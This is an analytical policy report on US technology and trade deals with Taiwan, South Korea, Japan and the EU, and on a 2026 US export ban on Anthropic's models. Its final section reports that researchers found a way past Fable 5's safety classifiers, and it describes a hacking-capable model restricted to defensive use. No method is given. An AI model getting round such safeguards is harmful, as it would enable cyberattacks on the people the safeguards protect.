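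TSMC's second factory in Arizona should start making 3-nanometre chips in 2027, and a third should make 2-nanometre chips by the end of the decade. In March 2025 the company raised its planned American investment from 65 to 165 billion dollars, and in July 2026 it said it would spend another 100 billion on American capacity, according to the Associated Press' *GlobalFoundries to open two new chip plants in New York* (2026). TSMC was already expanding in Arizona before Trump returned to office, so it is hard to say how much of this the tariffs caused. However, he was threatening chip tariffs when TSMC raised its investment in March 2025, which suggests the threats had some effect.

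Arizona cannot yet produce finished AI chips without Taiwan. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC celebrated the first wafer made in Arizona for Blackwell, then Nvidia's newest line of AI processors. But the processors still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, the step that joins them to their high-bandwidth memory. TSMC and the American company Amkor are planning packaging plants in Arizona, and Amkor expects to start production in 2028.

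### Whether moving factories weakens Taiwan

In 2025 TSMC's management expected Arizona to have about 30 per cent of the company's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips once the factories there were complete. North American customers provide about three quarters of TSMC's revenue. If they also buy three quarters of its most advanced chips, and get everything Arizona makes, the Arizona factories could meet 40 per cent of their needs. A war that stopped production in Taiwan would leave them without the other 60 per cent. If Arizona's share of capacity rose to half, the shortfall would be a third.

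On these numbers, the American stake in Taiwan will remain very large into the 2030s. The figures also leave out the Arizona plants' dependence on Taiwan, where TSMC does most of its research and develops each new process before plants abroad can adopt it. The shield would be in more danger if Lutnick achieved his goal of moving 40 per cent of the whole supply chain to the United States, particularly if research moved too.

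The counterargument to the fear that Taiwan will lose its shield is that moving chip production to the United States ties the two more closely together. TSMC is now a large employer in Arizona, a swing state, and members of Congress from both parties have an interest in its success. Taiwan's dominance in chips has also hurt its standing with Trump, who has complained for years that Taiwan took America's chip business and said in 2024 that it should pay for its own defence. If Taiwan's government had refused to share production, it might have kept its factories but lost some of his goodwill.

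The evidence for this reply is thin so far. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026) reports that in September, eight months after the January agreement, the White House was still holding up an arms package for Taiwan worth more than 14 billion dollars, which Trump had called "a very good negotiating chip" with China. Taiwan is also only an observer in Pax Silica. The investment has brought Taiwan lower tariffs, and perhaps supporters in Arizona, but no firmer promise of protection. Taiwan's rule on keeping the newest processes at home is therefore a sensible precaution, since Taiwan can loosen it later but could not easily bring back a research centre that had left.

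### South Korea's 350 billion dollars

South Korea agreed in July 2025 to invest 350 billion dollars in the United States, including 150 billion for shipbuilding, in return for a cut in the general US tariff on its goods from 25 to 15 per cent (Yonhap's *1st US project under tariff pact nears finish line* (2026)). The two governments then argued for three months over what form the investment would take. American officials wanted most of it in cash, but the total was more than 80 per cent of South Korea's foreign currency reserves, and President Lee warned that paying in cash could cause a crisis like that of 1997, when the country needed an international bailout.

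South Korea agreed in the autumn to invest 200 billion dollars in cash, at most 20 billion a year, and to support shipbuilding through a looser mix of investment, loans and guarantees. It also secured a promise that its chips would get terms no worse than Taiwan's. Its negotiators improved the deal considerably, but the terms on profit still favour the United States. The two countries split a project's income equally until South Korea has recovered its money with interest. After that, the United States takes 90 per cent.

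Suppose South Korea invests 10 billion dollars in a power plant, at 4 per cent interest. To recover the money with interest in 20 years, South Korea needs about 740 million dollars a year. It gets only half of the income, so the plant has to earn about 1.47 billion dollars a year, or nearly 15 per cent of its cost. If the plant earned 10 per cent, recovery would take about 41 years. Under the agreement, the two sides can change the split if 20 years looks too short, but South Korea would have to negotiate that with a future American government.

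This helps explain why the money has moved so slowly. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea's 1st US investment project stalled over unclear terms* that the first project, a gas-fired plant in Texas that will supply AI data centres, stalled over ownership and over who would pay if costs rose. The government confirmed the project in September despite doubts about its profitability. Ko reports that South Korea had paid 2.4 billion dollars, or 0.7 per cent of the total, by early October. Meanwhile, Trump was threatening to double tariffs unless South Korea also joined a 54-billion-dollar gas project in Alaska.

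Lutnick warned South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix in September that they could face tariffs unless they expanded production in America (The Korea Daily's *US semiconductor tariffs* (2026)). Samsung is building a large factory in Texas, and SK Hynix plans to package high-bandwidth memory in Indiana. Both also need permission each year from Lutnick's Commerce Department to supply their factories in China, so the department can put pressure on them there too.

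### The raid in Georgia

On 4 September 2025, during the dispute over cash, American immigration officers raided a battery plant that Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building near Savannah, Georgia. They detained 475 people, 317 of them South Korean. Many were specialists whom subcontractors had sent on short-term business visas or visa waivers to install equipment. American officials said the detainees were working illegally. Korean companies had complained for years that the United States offered no practical visa for this kind of work.

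South Korean television showed the workers in chains. South Korea's government sent its foreign minister to Washington and chartered a plane, which brought 316 of the South Koreans home a week later. Lee said companies would now hesitate to invest in America, and Hyundai said the plant would open at least two to three months late. The two governments later agreed that short business visas cover installing and repairing equipment, and Trump said foreign experts should come to train American workers.

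The plant makes car batteries, but chip factories also need foreign specialists. In 2024 about half of TSMC's 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan. South Korea still signed its investment agreement two months after the raid. But the raid weakened the idea that the money was going into a shared project, because one part of the US government had arrested people building the kind of Korean factories that another part was demanding.

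### Japan's 550 billion dollars

Japan agreed to its deal a week before South Korea, and some of its terms are harsher. Under a memorandum of September 2025, Trump chooses projects on the advice of a committee that Lutnick chairs. Japan then has 45 business days to provide the money, mostly through loans, investment and guarantees from state-backed lenders. Japan can refuse, but the United States can then raise tariffs on Japanese goods again. The deal has no annual limit like South Korea's, although the investments should all be in place by January 2029.

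By July 2026 the United States and Japan had agreed on six energy projects worth about 109 billion dollars, a fifth of the pact's 550 billion dollars, according to 观察者网. The projects include gas-fired power stations and small nuclear reactors. In September Japan's trade minister, Ryosei Akazawa, said that AI and chips would be important in the next round (Stan (2026), in *Japan says progress made on $550B pact*).

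In October GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, announced two factories in New York State with up to $21 billion of Japanese financing. One should open in 2029. Trump said that the US government would receive shares in the company, and Dina (2026), in *GlobalFoundries to run two Japan-funded fabs as US stake rises to 7%*, reports that the government's stake will rise to 7 per cent. The factories will strengthen American chip supplies, but they will not replace TSMC, because GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced processes in 2018. It makes simpler chips, including some for the optical links in data centres.

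Japan has begun to object openly. Akazawa sent Lutnick two letters demanding that he withdraw a request to fund small nuclear reactors and mineral projects, according to AsiaOne's *Japan protests US demands to fund nuclear reactors, mineral projects, FT reports* (2026). Akazawa complained that nobody had settled who would be liable for a nuclear accident, and doubted that some of the mineral projects could make money.

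### The technology agreements of October 2025

The Trump administration has also offered cooperation without an investment target. On 28 and 29 October 2025, during Trump's tour of Asia, American officials signed a "Technology Prosperity Deal" with Japan and another with South Korea. Both cover AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and other fields. The governments promised to coordinate research and AI exports, to favour rules that help innovation, and to have their AI safety institutes work together. Neither agreement is legally binding or has a budget of its own.

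It is hard to find AI research that these agreements caused. In January 2026, Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois agreed to work on AI for science with Nvidia and two Japanese partners, the research institute RIKEN and the computer maker Fujitsu. But Argonne and RIKEN had already agreed in 2024 to cooperate. That year, American and Japanese companies also put $110 million into AI research partnerships between four universities in the two countries, more than either of the 2025 agreements guarantees. For South Korea, the most concrete result of that week was a commercial one, Nvidia's announced plan to supply the country with more than 260,000 AI chips.

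The agreements could still be useful if officials use them to fund joint work. But the United States could also withhold them during disputes with its allies. In December 2025 it suspended a similar agreement with Britain because of trade disputes, including over Britain's food standards and its tax on digital companies.

### A shared industrial base or payment under threat

The argument that these deals build a shared industrial base is strongest for Taiwan. TSMC will own its American factories, keep the profits and be closer to its largest customers, and it might have built many of the factories anyway. Japanese and Korean companies can win contracts to supply the power plants. The United States and its allies also need more chip factories outside the range of Chinese missiles, because a war over Taiwan would hurt the allies' industries as badly as America's.

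The terms for Japan and South Korea look much more like payment under threat. Both have to finance projects that the US president chooses, give up most of the later profits and face higher tariffs if they refuse. South Korea exported goods worth about 128 billion dollars to the United States in 2024, so by a rough calculation, a tariff cut of ten percentage points saves its exporters at most about 13 billion a year. That is less than the 20 billion in cash South Korea may have to invest each year. The American economist Dean Baker argued in 2025 that South Korea would do better to refuse and spend the money helping its exporters.

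Baker's comparison is too harsh, because an investment, unlike a subsidy, can earn its money back. It also leaves out the roughly 28,500 American troops in South Korea. Their presence means that no Korean government can treat a quarrel with Washington as only about tariffs, which is a good reason to doubt that two equals would have reached the same deal. According to Scott, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Asian ministers in August 2025 that "we are ready to make deals under the dealmaker in chief". For Japan and South Korea, much of the dealmaking was about limiting what they had to pay.

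Partners who believed in the projects would hurry to fund them, while partners acting under threat would sign quickly but delay payment. South Korea had paid less than one per cent after fourteen months, and Japan is disputing individual projects. This is consistent with pressure, but large investments are always slow to start, and both governments have genuine questions about costs. They also have a reason to delay, because Trump's term ends in January 2029 and his successor may ask for less.

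## The European Union: digital rules and technological sovereignty

The European Union made its tariff deal with Trump in the same summer as Japan and South Korea, but its main dispute with Washington is over digital rules. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine American technology companies billions of euros and order them to change their products. It also wants European governments to depend less on those companies, while the Trump administration wants Europe to rely on American AI.

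### The three laws

Three EU laws matter most to American AI companies. They apply to any company that serves European customers, wherever it has its headquarters.

| Law | Who it mainly affects | Main duties | Largest fine, as a share of worldwide sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (2024) | Makers of general-purpose models; makers and users of "high-risk" AI | Document and test AI systems, manage their risks | 3% for general-purpose models, 7% for banned uses |
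| Digital Services Act, or DSA (2022) | Online platforms, especially those with more than 45 million EU users a month | Act on reports of illegal content, assess risks to the public, give auditors and researchers access | 6% |
| Digital Markets Act, or DMA (2022) | "Gatekeepers", the very large companies that other businesses need to reach customers | Let competitors connect to their products, stop favouring their own services | 10%, or 20% for repeat offences |

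Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required any company that launches a general-purpose model in the EU to document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) explains that the most powerful models fall into a stricter category. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The model's maker must test it for serious dangers, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed a voluntary code for meeting these duties, but Meta refused.

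The DSA is mostly about social media, though the Commission used it in January 2026 to investigate X over sexualised images of real people made with its chatbot, Grok. The DMA has a more direct effect on competition in AI. In July 2026 the Commission told Google to give competing AI services equal access to features on Android phones, and to share search data with other search engines, according to *Google must open Android and search to AI rivals, says EU* (EUbusiness, 2026).

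### What Washington objects to

Before December 2026 the Commission had named seven gatekeepers under the DMA. One was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and the other six were American or had American owners. Trump's claim that digital taxes and market rules like these "give a complete pass to China's largest Tech Companies" is therefore wrong about the DMA. ITIF (2026), an American think tank that takes funding from technology companies, quotes his statement.

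The Commission responds that it chose the companies by size. But European lawmakers knew which companies would meet the thresholds when they set them, and the American complaint is based on this. In *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*, another ITIF report, Broadbent, Balbontin and colleagues (2026) call the DMA a discriminatory regime aimed at America's biggest technology companies, though they still prefer a negotiated solution.

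A complaint by Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, bears more on the AI race. He calls the orders on Android and search "a de facto forced technology transfer" in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026). Google would certainly lose an advantage, but OpenAI and other American competitors could gain from the orders, so it is less clear that the United States as a whole would lose.

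### Tariffs, investigations and visa bans

The Trump administration put the DMA and DSA under review in February 2025, as the law firm Skadden notes in *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025). That August, Trump threatened to raise tariffs on countries that have digital taxes or regulations and to restrict exports of American chips to them. Four days earlier, the EU had said it would buy $40 billion worth of those chips.

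In September the Commission fined Google nearly 3 billion euros over its advertising business. Trump responded by threatening an investigation under Section 301, the law on unfair trade practices (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*).

The dispute got worse in December 2025, when the Commission fined X 120 million euros under the DSA, partly for selling blue check marks that made accounts look verified. Greer's office then threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists the software company SAP and the French AI company Mistral among those the office named. Mistral is Europe's best-known maker of large AI models, so restrictions on it would have made Europe more dependent on American models.

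On 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, who had overseen the DSA as a European commissioner, and the other four worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, has called American pressure tactics "blackmail", according to the consultancy Control Risks.

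The threats continued in 2026. In June Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on goods from EU countries that planned new digital taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). The Commission does not control these national taxes. On 23 July it fined Google another 890 million euros, this time under the DMA, for steering users towards its own services. Trump announced a trade investigation the next day and wrote that the United States was not a "PIGGYBANK" for Europe (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

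### What the EU gave up and what it kept

In the joint statement of August 2025, the EU agreed to remove its tariffs on American industrial goods. It also said it intended to buy $750 billion of American energy by 2028 and expected European companies to invest $600 billion in the United States. In return, the United States capped its tariffs on most European goods at 15 per cent, including any future tariff on chips. The planned purchases are only intentions, because the Commission cannot order companies to buy American gas or processors.

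The chip purchases were a small concession by the EU, because it needed the chips anyway. The Commission plans up to five "gigafactories", computing centres for training AI, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. At roughly 40,000 dollars a chip, the chips for all five would cost 20 billion dollars, half of the 40 billion in the statement.

On digital rules, both sides promised to deal with "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU also ruled out making companies such as Netflix pay telecoms operators for the traffic they cause, but it did not promise to change the DMA or the DSA. Greer reads the text more broadly, and said in December 2025 that it contained "language about no discrimination against US digital actors", according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer 'Disappointed' in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025). Each side can therefore accuse the other of breaking the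 agreement.

The EU's largest retreat was on the AI Act. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and governments gave final approval on 29 June 2026 (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)). Most of these rules will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as machinery from August 2028. The revision kept the duties on general-purpose models and banned apps that make fake nude images of people without their consent.

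It is hard to say how much of the delay was a concession to Washington. American pressure probably contributed, but the Commission had enough reasons of its own to delay. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and dozens of European companies, including ASML, Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause.

The Commission has been firmer on the DMA, though cautious about the size of its fines. The July fine on Google was about 0.25 per cent of its parent company's annual sales, while the law allows up to 10 per cent. In August 2026 the Commission closed a long case against Apple after the company offered app developers new terms. Datta (2026) writes in *L'UE peine à bousculer les géants de la tech* that observers doubt the law has changed the market as much as its drafters had hoped.

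### The position in December 2026

The American and European governments are discussing the DMA while threatening each other. According to Broadbent and colleagues, Greer said in April that the talks were the first ever on the subject. After the July fine, he said that real dialogue was possible only "during a ceasefire". Trump's announcement that month did not by itself open an investigation, because Greer's office would first have to publish a notice and define the scope, which it had not done by 27 July (TrendForce, 2026).

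On 25 November Greer proposed a 15 per cent tariff on the EU under Section 301, citing excess manufacturing capacity rather than digital rules (USTR (2026)). The rate matches the ceiling in the 2025 deal. According to 冯 (2026), the tariff would help replace those the Supreme Court struck down and could take effect in February or March 2027, after a hearing in January. The Commission rejects the claim that Europe is a source of structural overcapacity.

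Two weeks later, on 8 December, the Commission named Amazon and Microsoft as the first gatekeepers for cloud computing. It found that the technical features of their services make it hard for businesses to switch providers, and that the companies' investments in AI strengthen their hold on these customers (EUbusiness' *Amazon, Microsoft cloud services must comply with EU internet rules* (2026)). The companies have six months to comply. Ribera also promised further investigations into AI and cloud services (Stanciuc's *EU competition chief promises more DMA and antitrust investigations* (2026)). The tariff threats have not stopped the Commission from applying the DMA, although they may have kept the fines down.

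### How dependent Europe is

Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at the British defence think tank RUSI, writes in *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty* that Europe gets more than four fifths of its digital technology from abroad. Three non-European companies hold roughly 70 per cent of its cloud market. European providers have about 15 per cent (Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*). Synergy Research Group estimates that their share was nearly twice that in 2017.

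The EU also makes less than 10 per cent of the world's chips and imports nearly all of the most advanced ones from Asia and the United States, according to The Next Web's *EU tech sovereignty package*. The Dutch company ASML gives Europe a chokepoint in chipmaking through its lithography machines, but this does not secure the software that hospitals and other European services need to keep running.

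European officials worry about who can read their data or cut off their services. A 2018 US law lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French consent. That spring, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email account after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not cut off services to the court itself, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

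### The Greenland crisis

In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries, including Denmark, Germany, France and the Netherlands, until Denmark agreed to sell Greenland. The tariffs were to start at 10 per cent in February and rise to 25 per cent in June. The eight countries had sent small numbers of soldiers to Greenland after Trump refused to rule out taking the island by force. He dropped both threats on 21 January, after meeting NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, at Davos.

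The European Parliament suspended its work on the tariff cuts the EU had promised in 2025. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for the EU to consider using its anti-coercion instrument, a 2023 law that allows it to restrict a foreign country's services and access to public contracts. The EU has never used the instrument. American cloud and software companies would have been obvious targets, but European governments could hardly have cut them off without disrupting their own work.

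The sovereignty policy predates the crisis. The Commission had announced its plan for a cloud law in April 2025, and France had been moving officials away from American video-call software before it made the change compulsory in late January. But before the crisis, European planning for a hostile power that might attack a member's territory or shut off its technology had mostly concerned Russia and China. Denmark now had to consider the same risk from the United States, its most important ally, whose software many of its public offices used. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, published in April 2026 by the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes "unprecedented concern" in Europe about the credibility of American protection. It attributes this concern to Trump's return and his National Security Strategy, so Greenland was probably one cause among several.

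### The sovereignty package

On 3 June 2026, after several postponements, the Commission presented its Technological Sovereignty Package. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe "cannot afford to depend on others" for the technologies that run its hospitals and power grids (European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026)). The same month, the United States banned foreign access to Anthropic's models, which illustrated the risk of such dependence.

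The main proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act, would sort cloud services for the public sector into four levels, and each government would decide which level its data need. The table combines the accounts by Jarnecki and by Blancato (2026), in *EU Tech Sovereignty Package*.

| Level | Main condition | Could American companies qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data stay in the EU | Yes |
| 2 | Audits and protection against foreign control | Yes, through ventures with a European majority owner |
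| 3 | No foreign control; staff in the EU | Only if the Commission makes an exception for their country |
| 4 | Full European development and control | No |

Blancato expects only about 1 per cent of public-sector data to need the fourth level. The proposal also has no "Buy European" rule, because the Commission wanted to avoid American retaliation. France wants to favour European suppliers, while Germany wants a more open approach. Yet Jarnecki notes that France's domestic intelligence agency extended its contract with the American company Palantir in December 2025, while the French government was promoting European alternatives.

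The Commission wants European providers to increase their share of the EU cloud market from 15 to 30 per cent by 2035. It also wants the EU's data-centre capacity to at least triple. If sales grew in line with capacity, a market worth 100 today would be worth 300. European providers' sales would rise from 15 to 90, and other providers' from 85 to 210. American companies could lose a large part of their market share and still more than double their European business.

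The Commission wants to double the EU's share of world chip production to 20 per cent by 2030 (The National (2026)). The first Chips Act had the same target but largely failed to raise the share. In 2025, Intel cancelled the largest planned factory, in Magdeburg, Germany. The new Chips Act would support a European factory for the most advanced AI chips and try to create more European customers for them. Blancato thinks the new act will increase manufacturing only modestly and do more for chip design.

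The policy on models relies mostly on computing power and on Mistral. ASML invested 1.3 billion euros in Mistral in 2025 and became its largest shareholder, and the French armed forces have agreed to use its models. Washington cannot simply order Mistral to cut off European governments. But Mistral trains its models on Nvidia chips, and the gigafactories will probably use them too, so the US government could still limit Mistral's growth through export controls.

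Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists the planned investments: 120 billion euros for chips, 200 billion for data centres by 2036, 100 billion for cloud services, AI and gigafactories, and 2 billion for open-source software. These figures are mostly targets for total investment. Public money is meant to attract private investors, who would have to supply much of the total. The laws also need the agreement of the European Parliament and national governments, which the law firm Osborne Clarke thinks is unlikely before the end of 2027 (*EU's technological sovereignty package sets new direction for the digital economy* (2026)).

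### RAND's four scenarios

In her July 2026 study for RAND, Giambertoni asks which kinds of cooperation with Europe would benefit the United States as AI develops. She builds four scenarios by varying whether the profits from AI go mainly to general-purpose models or to specialised ones, for example in medicine or manufacturing, and how openly developers release their most advanced models. The scenarios would probably leave Europe in roughly these positions.

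| | Advanced models mostly closed | Advanced models mostly open |
|---|---|---|
| **Profits go to general-purpose models** | Europe pays American laboratories for access, and ASML is its main asset | Europe can run the best models itself if it has enough chips and energy |
| **Profits go to specialised models** | European industry has valuable data and expertise but builds on rented models | European industry can adapt models to its own data and keep more of the profit |

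Giambertoni suggests that governments can tell which future is arriving by tracking the gap in test scores between proprietary and open models and comparing the profit margins of general-purpose and specialised AI companies. She recommends adjusting three forms of cooperation as these measures change.

She finds two other measures worthwhile in all four scenarios and wants governments to start them now. One is to make American and European testing, evaluation and standards compatible, so that a laboratory could test a model once and use the results on both sides of the Atlantic. This would be useful for both open and closed models. The other is to make the supply of lithography machines more resilient, since every scenario depends on advanced chips. The MATCH Act could work against this if it cuts ASML's research budget or turns the Dutch government against further cooperation.

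Contrary to a common American complaint, she attributes the regulatory burden on companies to the combined effect of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, the EU's privacy law), industry-specific rules and national policies, rather than to the AI Act itself. A German hospital that buys an AI system to read scans, for example, has to comply with privacy law, medical-device rules and German hospital law, whatever the AI Act requires. If she is right, delaying parts of the Act will bring companies less relief than they hope. But most of the high-risk rules had not yet taken effect when she published, so her finding could change once they do.

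### Do European rules weaken the coalition?

The American case is partly about scale. Kucik (2026), in *Building Trusted AI Ecosystems*, warns that incompatible standards, duplicate infrastructure and competing sovereignty projects could leave the allies without the scale they need to compete. He thinks this fragmentation may threaten Western technological leadership more than outside competitors do. There is also some evidence that the rules delay American products, since Apple withheld its AI features from European iPhones for months and blamed the DMA. Sovereign cloud services may also cost more, and armed forces that use different systems may find it harder to work together.

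It is much harder to show that European rules have slowed American laboratories in their race with China. The EU's duties on frontier models resemble those that some American states now impose. California requires transparency from frontier developers, New York requires incident reports, and Illinois has passed a law requiring independent safety audits, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *How Wide is the Atlantic* (2026). If such duties seriously hurt American laboratories in the race, the federal government would have a problem with state laws as well as European ones.

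European officials reply that greater autonomy would make Europe a better partner. In a document published by the Council of the EU, the Commission writes that sovereignty "does not mean isolation, protectionism, or tech decoupling". The Commission committed to join Pax Silica the same week it presented the package. *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) argues that Europe should invest in its own infrastructure and warns that deregulation could weaken democratic oversight and the EU's credibility in setting standards.

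The American government has long made a similar argument about defence, telling Europeans to rely on it less. A Europe with its own cloud services and models would be harder for China or Russia to disable, and could keep more of its AI running if a war over Taiwan cut off new chips. It would also be harder for Washington to pressure, which may be why the Trump administration wants European data centres to run on American technology even though it wants European armies to be self-reliant.

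Kucik, who supports the American export program, sees the same difficulty. He writes that Europeans may feel they are being asked to buy American technology and align their rules while getting little of the profit. He wants European companies to join the groups that sell AI packages abroad. Including them would cost Washington less than a trade war over the DMA, but American companies would have to share some of their sales.

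## The June 2026 ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models

Much of the EU's sovereignty policy is meant to protect Europeans if an American government cuts off technology they rely on. On 12 June 2026, nine days after the European Commission presented its sovereignty package, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest AI models. The order made no exception for allies. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The public version came back on 1 July.

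### Access before the order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws better than most human specialists. During a government test, it found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such a model can help a power company repair its systems or help a criminal break into them, so Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations for defensive work, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

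Allies got access slowly. At first only a few countries, including Britain, could test the model. On 1 June the European Commission confirmed an access agreement with Anthropic, according to PPC Land (2026). In early June Anthropic also extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. The programme then covered more than 15 countries and included healthcare, communications, power and water organisations, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026). But in mid-June no European bank had Mythos, and the EU was still seeking access to study it, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

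On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. It asked officials to design, by 1 August, a voluntary process for developers to give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" got them (Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026)). The order stated that it did not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing new models.

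A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the general public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking.

### The order of 12 June

American officials telephoned Anthropic on Friday 12 June. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the officials asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes and gave no details of the problem (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that day, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He wrote that the company now needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News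 Times, 2026). He also threatened criminal and civil penalties (PYMNTS, *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*).

Lawyers call this kind of document an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department uses it to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for something the published rules may allow. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

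Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two new legal claims in the ban. The first is that an AI model itself, as opposed to its trained parameters or code, is a controlled technology. The second is that using a model over the internet is an export, though the law firm says the department's earlier guidance on remote access suggested that it was not. An essay for the Harvard Law Review also doubts the department's legal theory, and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

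### Why a nationality rule shut out everyone

American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. A Dutch engineer therefore needed a licence to use Fable 5 whether in Chicago or Eindhoven. An American in Tokyo may have needed one too, because the letter also covered every foreign destination.

An internet company usually knows a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, none of which proves citizenship. Export law generally treats permanent residents of the United States as Americans, so Anthropic would have had to check immigration status as well. Colleagues who share a company account may also have different nationalities.

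Even a good check for foreign users would have missed many of them. If Fable 5 had 100 million foreign users and a check caught 99 per cent of them, a million would still have had access, and each could have exposed Anthropic to penalties. The order took effect immediately, so the company had no time to build a check. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom had helped build and run the models.

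If the order had given Anthropic a few weeks' notice, the company could have avoided the shutdown by asking business customers to certify who their users were, as exporters of other controlled technology do. But it would probably still have had to close the model to most of the public.

### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, exempting a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. A German engineer at an approved American power company could therefore use Mythos 5 to look for flaws, but a power company in Germany could not. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios,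 *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and deal with security risks, according to DW. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists further commitments to give the US government earlier access to the company's most capable models, report serious ways around its safeguards and set aside computing power for government tests. The company made no similar commitments to allied governments.

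| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | A small number of Glasswing partners | The general public |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | Approved American organisations | No customers |
| From 1 July | Approved American organisations, with wider access under discussion | The general public worldwide |

The last row shows that foreign organisations no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5, but Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the US government before giving them access. An informal ban had partly replaced the legal one for the strongest model.

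### What prompted the order

The best-documented explanation for the ban is that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic confirms that the order came after the government learned of the researchers' report, and administration officials gave Fox Business the same reason. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, would not tell Congress in July whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the problem with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global (2026)). The government has not published that evaluation.

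Another explanation concerns SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, which joined Glasswing in early June. Wired reported that the White House made Anthropic revoke the company's access because of alleged ties to China, which SK Telecom denies having. According to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, the company earned only about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and had seven employees there. But its parent, SK Group, has large Chinese interests, and its sister company SK Hynix, which runs chip factories in China, got access to Mythos in the same Glasswing expansion.

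Wired's unnamed sources said that Anthropic complied at once and that nobody threatened export controls at that point, so the episode probably did not directly cause the order. It may have made officials less willing to trust Anthropic a few days later, as the Washington Post reported (cited in The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*).

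Some observers thought the administration was using the June order to punish Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". The dispute is documented, but nobody has produced evidence that it led to the June order. Pure revenge is also less likely because on 26 June OpenAI, which was on better terms with the Pentagon, limited the launch of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

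Officials also blamed Anthropic's behaviour. One told Fox Business that the company had been reckless and had not taken their warning seriously. A source close to Anthropic replied that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything. Both accounts are anonymous and self-serving. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the true cause may never come out (Froman (2026), in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*).

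### The security case and Anthropic's objection

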